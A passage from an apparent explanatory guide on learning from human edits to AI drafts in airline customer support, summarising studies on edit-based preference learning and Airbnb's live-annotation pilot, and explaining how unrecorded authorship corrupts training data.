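The safest combination is probably a summary of the AI's own early attempts, Maria's messages in full under her name, and a note on what she settled.

### Learning from Maria's edits

The same question of who wrote what returns when the airline uses its chats to improve the AI. One method treats each edit as a sign of what the editor wanted. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024) applies it to writing tasks:

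1. The AI drafts a text.
2. The user edits it, and the software measures how much changed.
3. A language model compares the two versions and describes the preference behind the edit, such as "short sentences, no greeting".
4. The software stores that description with the task.
5. For a similar task, it retrieves the description and adds it to the AI's instructions.

This needs no retraining, and a person can read and correct what the system has learned. But an edit doesn't include the reason for it, so from step 5 of the refund chat, the system might infer "deduct the $180 cancellation charge" or "offer customers less money".

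The test could also treat an unedited draft as approval, because GPT-4 played the user and left a draft unchanged only after checking that it satisfied the preference. A contact centre lacks this advantage, because its software couldn't distinguish such approval from Maria's four-second click in step 6.

### Collecting corrections during live support

Airbnb's approach is to ask the staff. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, describe a pilot with 40 support workers in a message channel where customers expected an answer within hours. For each case they annotated, the workers did four things:

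1. They compared two AI drafts and marked how much better one was.
2. They recorded whether they used a draft, and why.
3. They rated the documents that the AI had relied on.
4. They pointed out any policy or other information that the AI had missed.

Reviewers and a language model then checked these answers against what the worker had sent, and Airbnb retrained its models on the results. The fourth step would explain the $240, because Maria could point to the missing fare rules.

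The pilot collected notes on more than 5,000 cases. The table compares the original system with two others, one trained on notes made outside live work and one trained on the notes made during it.

| Measure (0 to 1) | Original | Trained on offline notes | Trained on live notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found among the top 75 | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
| Share of the top 8 documents that were relevant | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
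| Helpfulness | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Correct citations | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Correct answers | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

Workers also adopted drafts 4.5 percent more often. The offline notes alone produced about 40 to 70 percent of each gain in the table, so the live method added only the rest. The live method also cut the time between updates from three months to weeks.

Live chat leaves less time for notes. In a follow-up with about 2,000 cases, delaying the note until after the reply made little difference to the first three steps. But for missing information, agreement with the reviewers was 76.5 percent when workers wrote the note immediately and 63.9 percent when they wrote it later.

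### When nobody recorded who wrote the text

Suppose 10 of 100 drafts are wrong, and operators read half of the drafts and fix every error they read. They correct five drafts and send 95 unedited, of which five are wrong. A system that counts "sent unedited" as "approved" learns from examples of which 5.3 percent are wrong. If it could pick out the 45 drafts that someone had read and left alone, the error rate would be zero. Real operators also miss errors in drafts they do read, so both rates would be higher in practice.

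Asking operators doesn't fully solve this. In Airbnb's pilot, workers' statements about whether they had adopted a draft scored only 0.775 out of 1 for agreement with what they had sent. An automatic filter for such conflicts and other faults removed 14.3 percent of the training examples for the search models and 34.5 percent of those for the model that writes replies. Without the filter, the search found a smaller share of the relevant documents (0.670 instead of 0.708).

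Knowing which drafts workers used also helped with training. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model on the drafts that workers preferred, helpfulness rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but correct citations fell from 0.123 to 0.109. Workers apparently preferred some drafts that they didn't use, and when the training data left those out, helpfulness was 0.718 and correct citations rose from 0.123 to 0.137.

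The opposite mistake is to train a model on AI text as if a human had written it. An airline that wants its AI to write like its best employees might train it on everything sent under Maria's name. The model would then learn its own sentence from Step 6 as an example of her work, and it would learn any false statement she missed as if she had approved it. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models repeatedly trained on earlier models' output gradually lose the rare cases in the original data, and in customer service those cases are often the ones that reach a person.

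Later research suggests that keeping the original human data in the training data largely prevents this decline, but the airline can do that only if it knows which data are human. From the refund chat, it could use step 4 as an example of Maria's writing and step 5 as a correction, with the fare rules attached. It should leave out step 6, since nothing shows that she read it.
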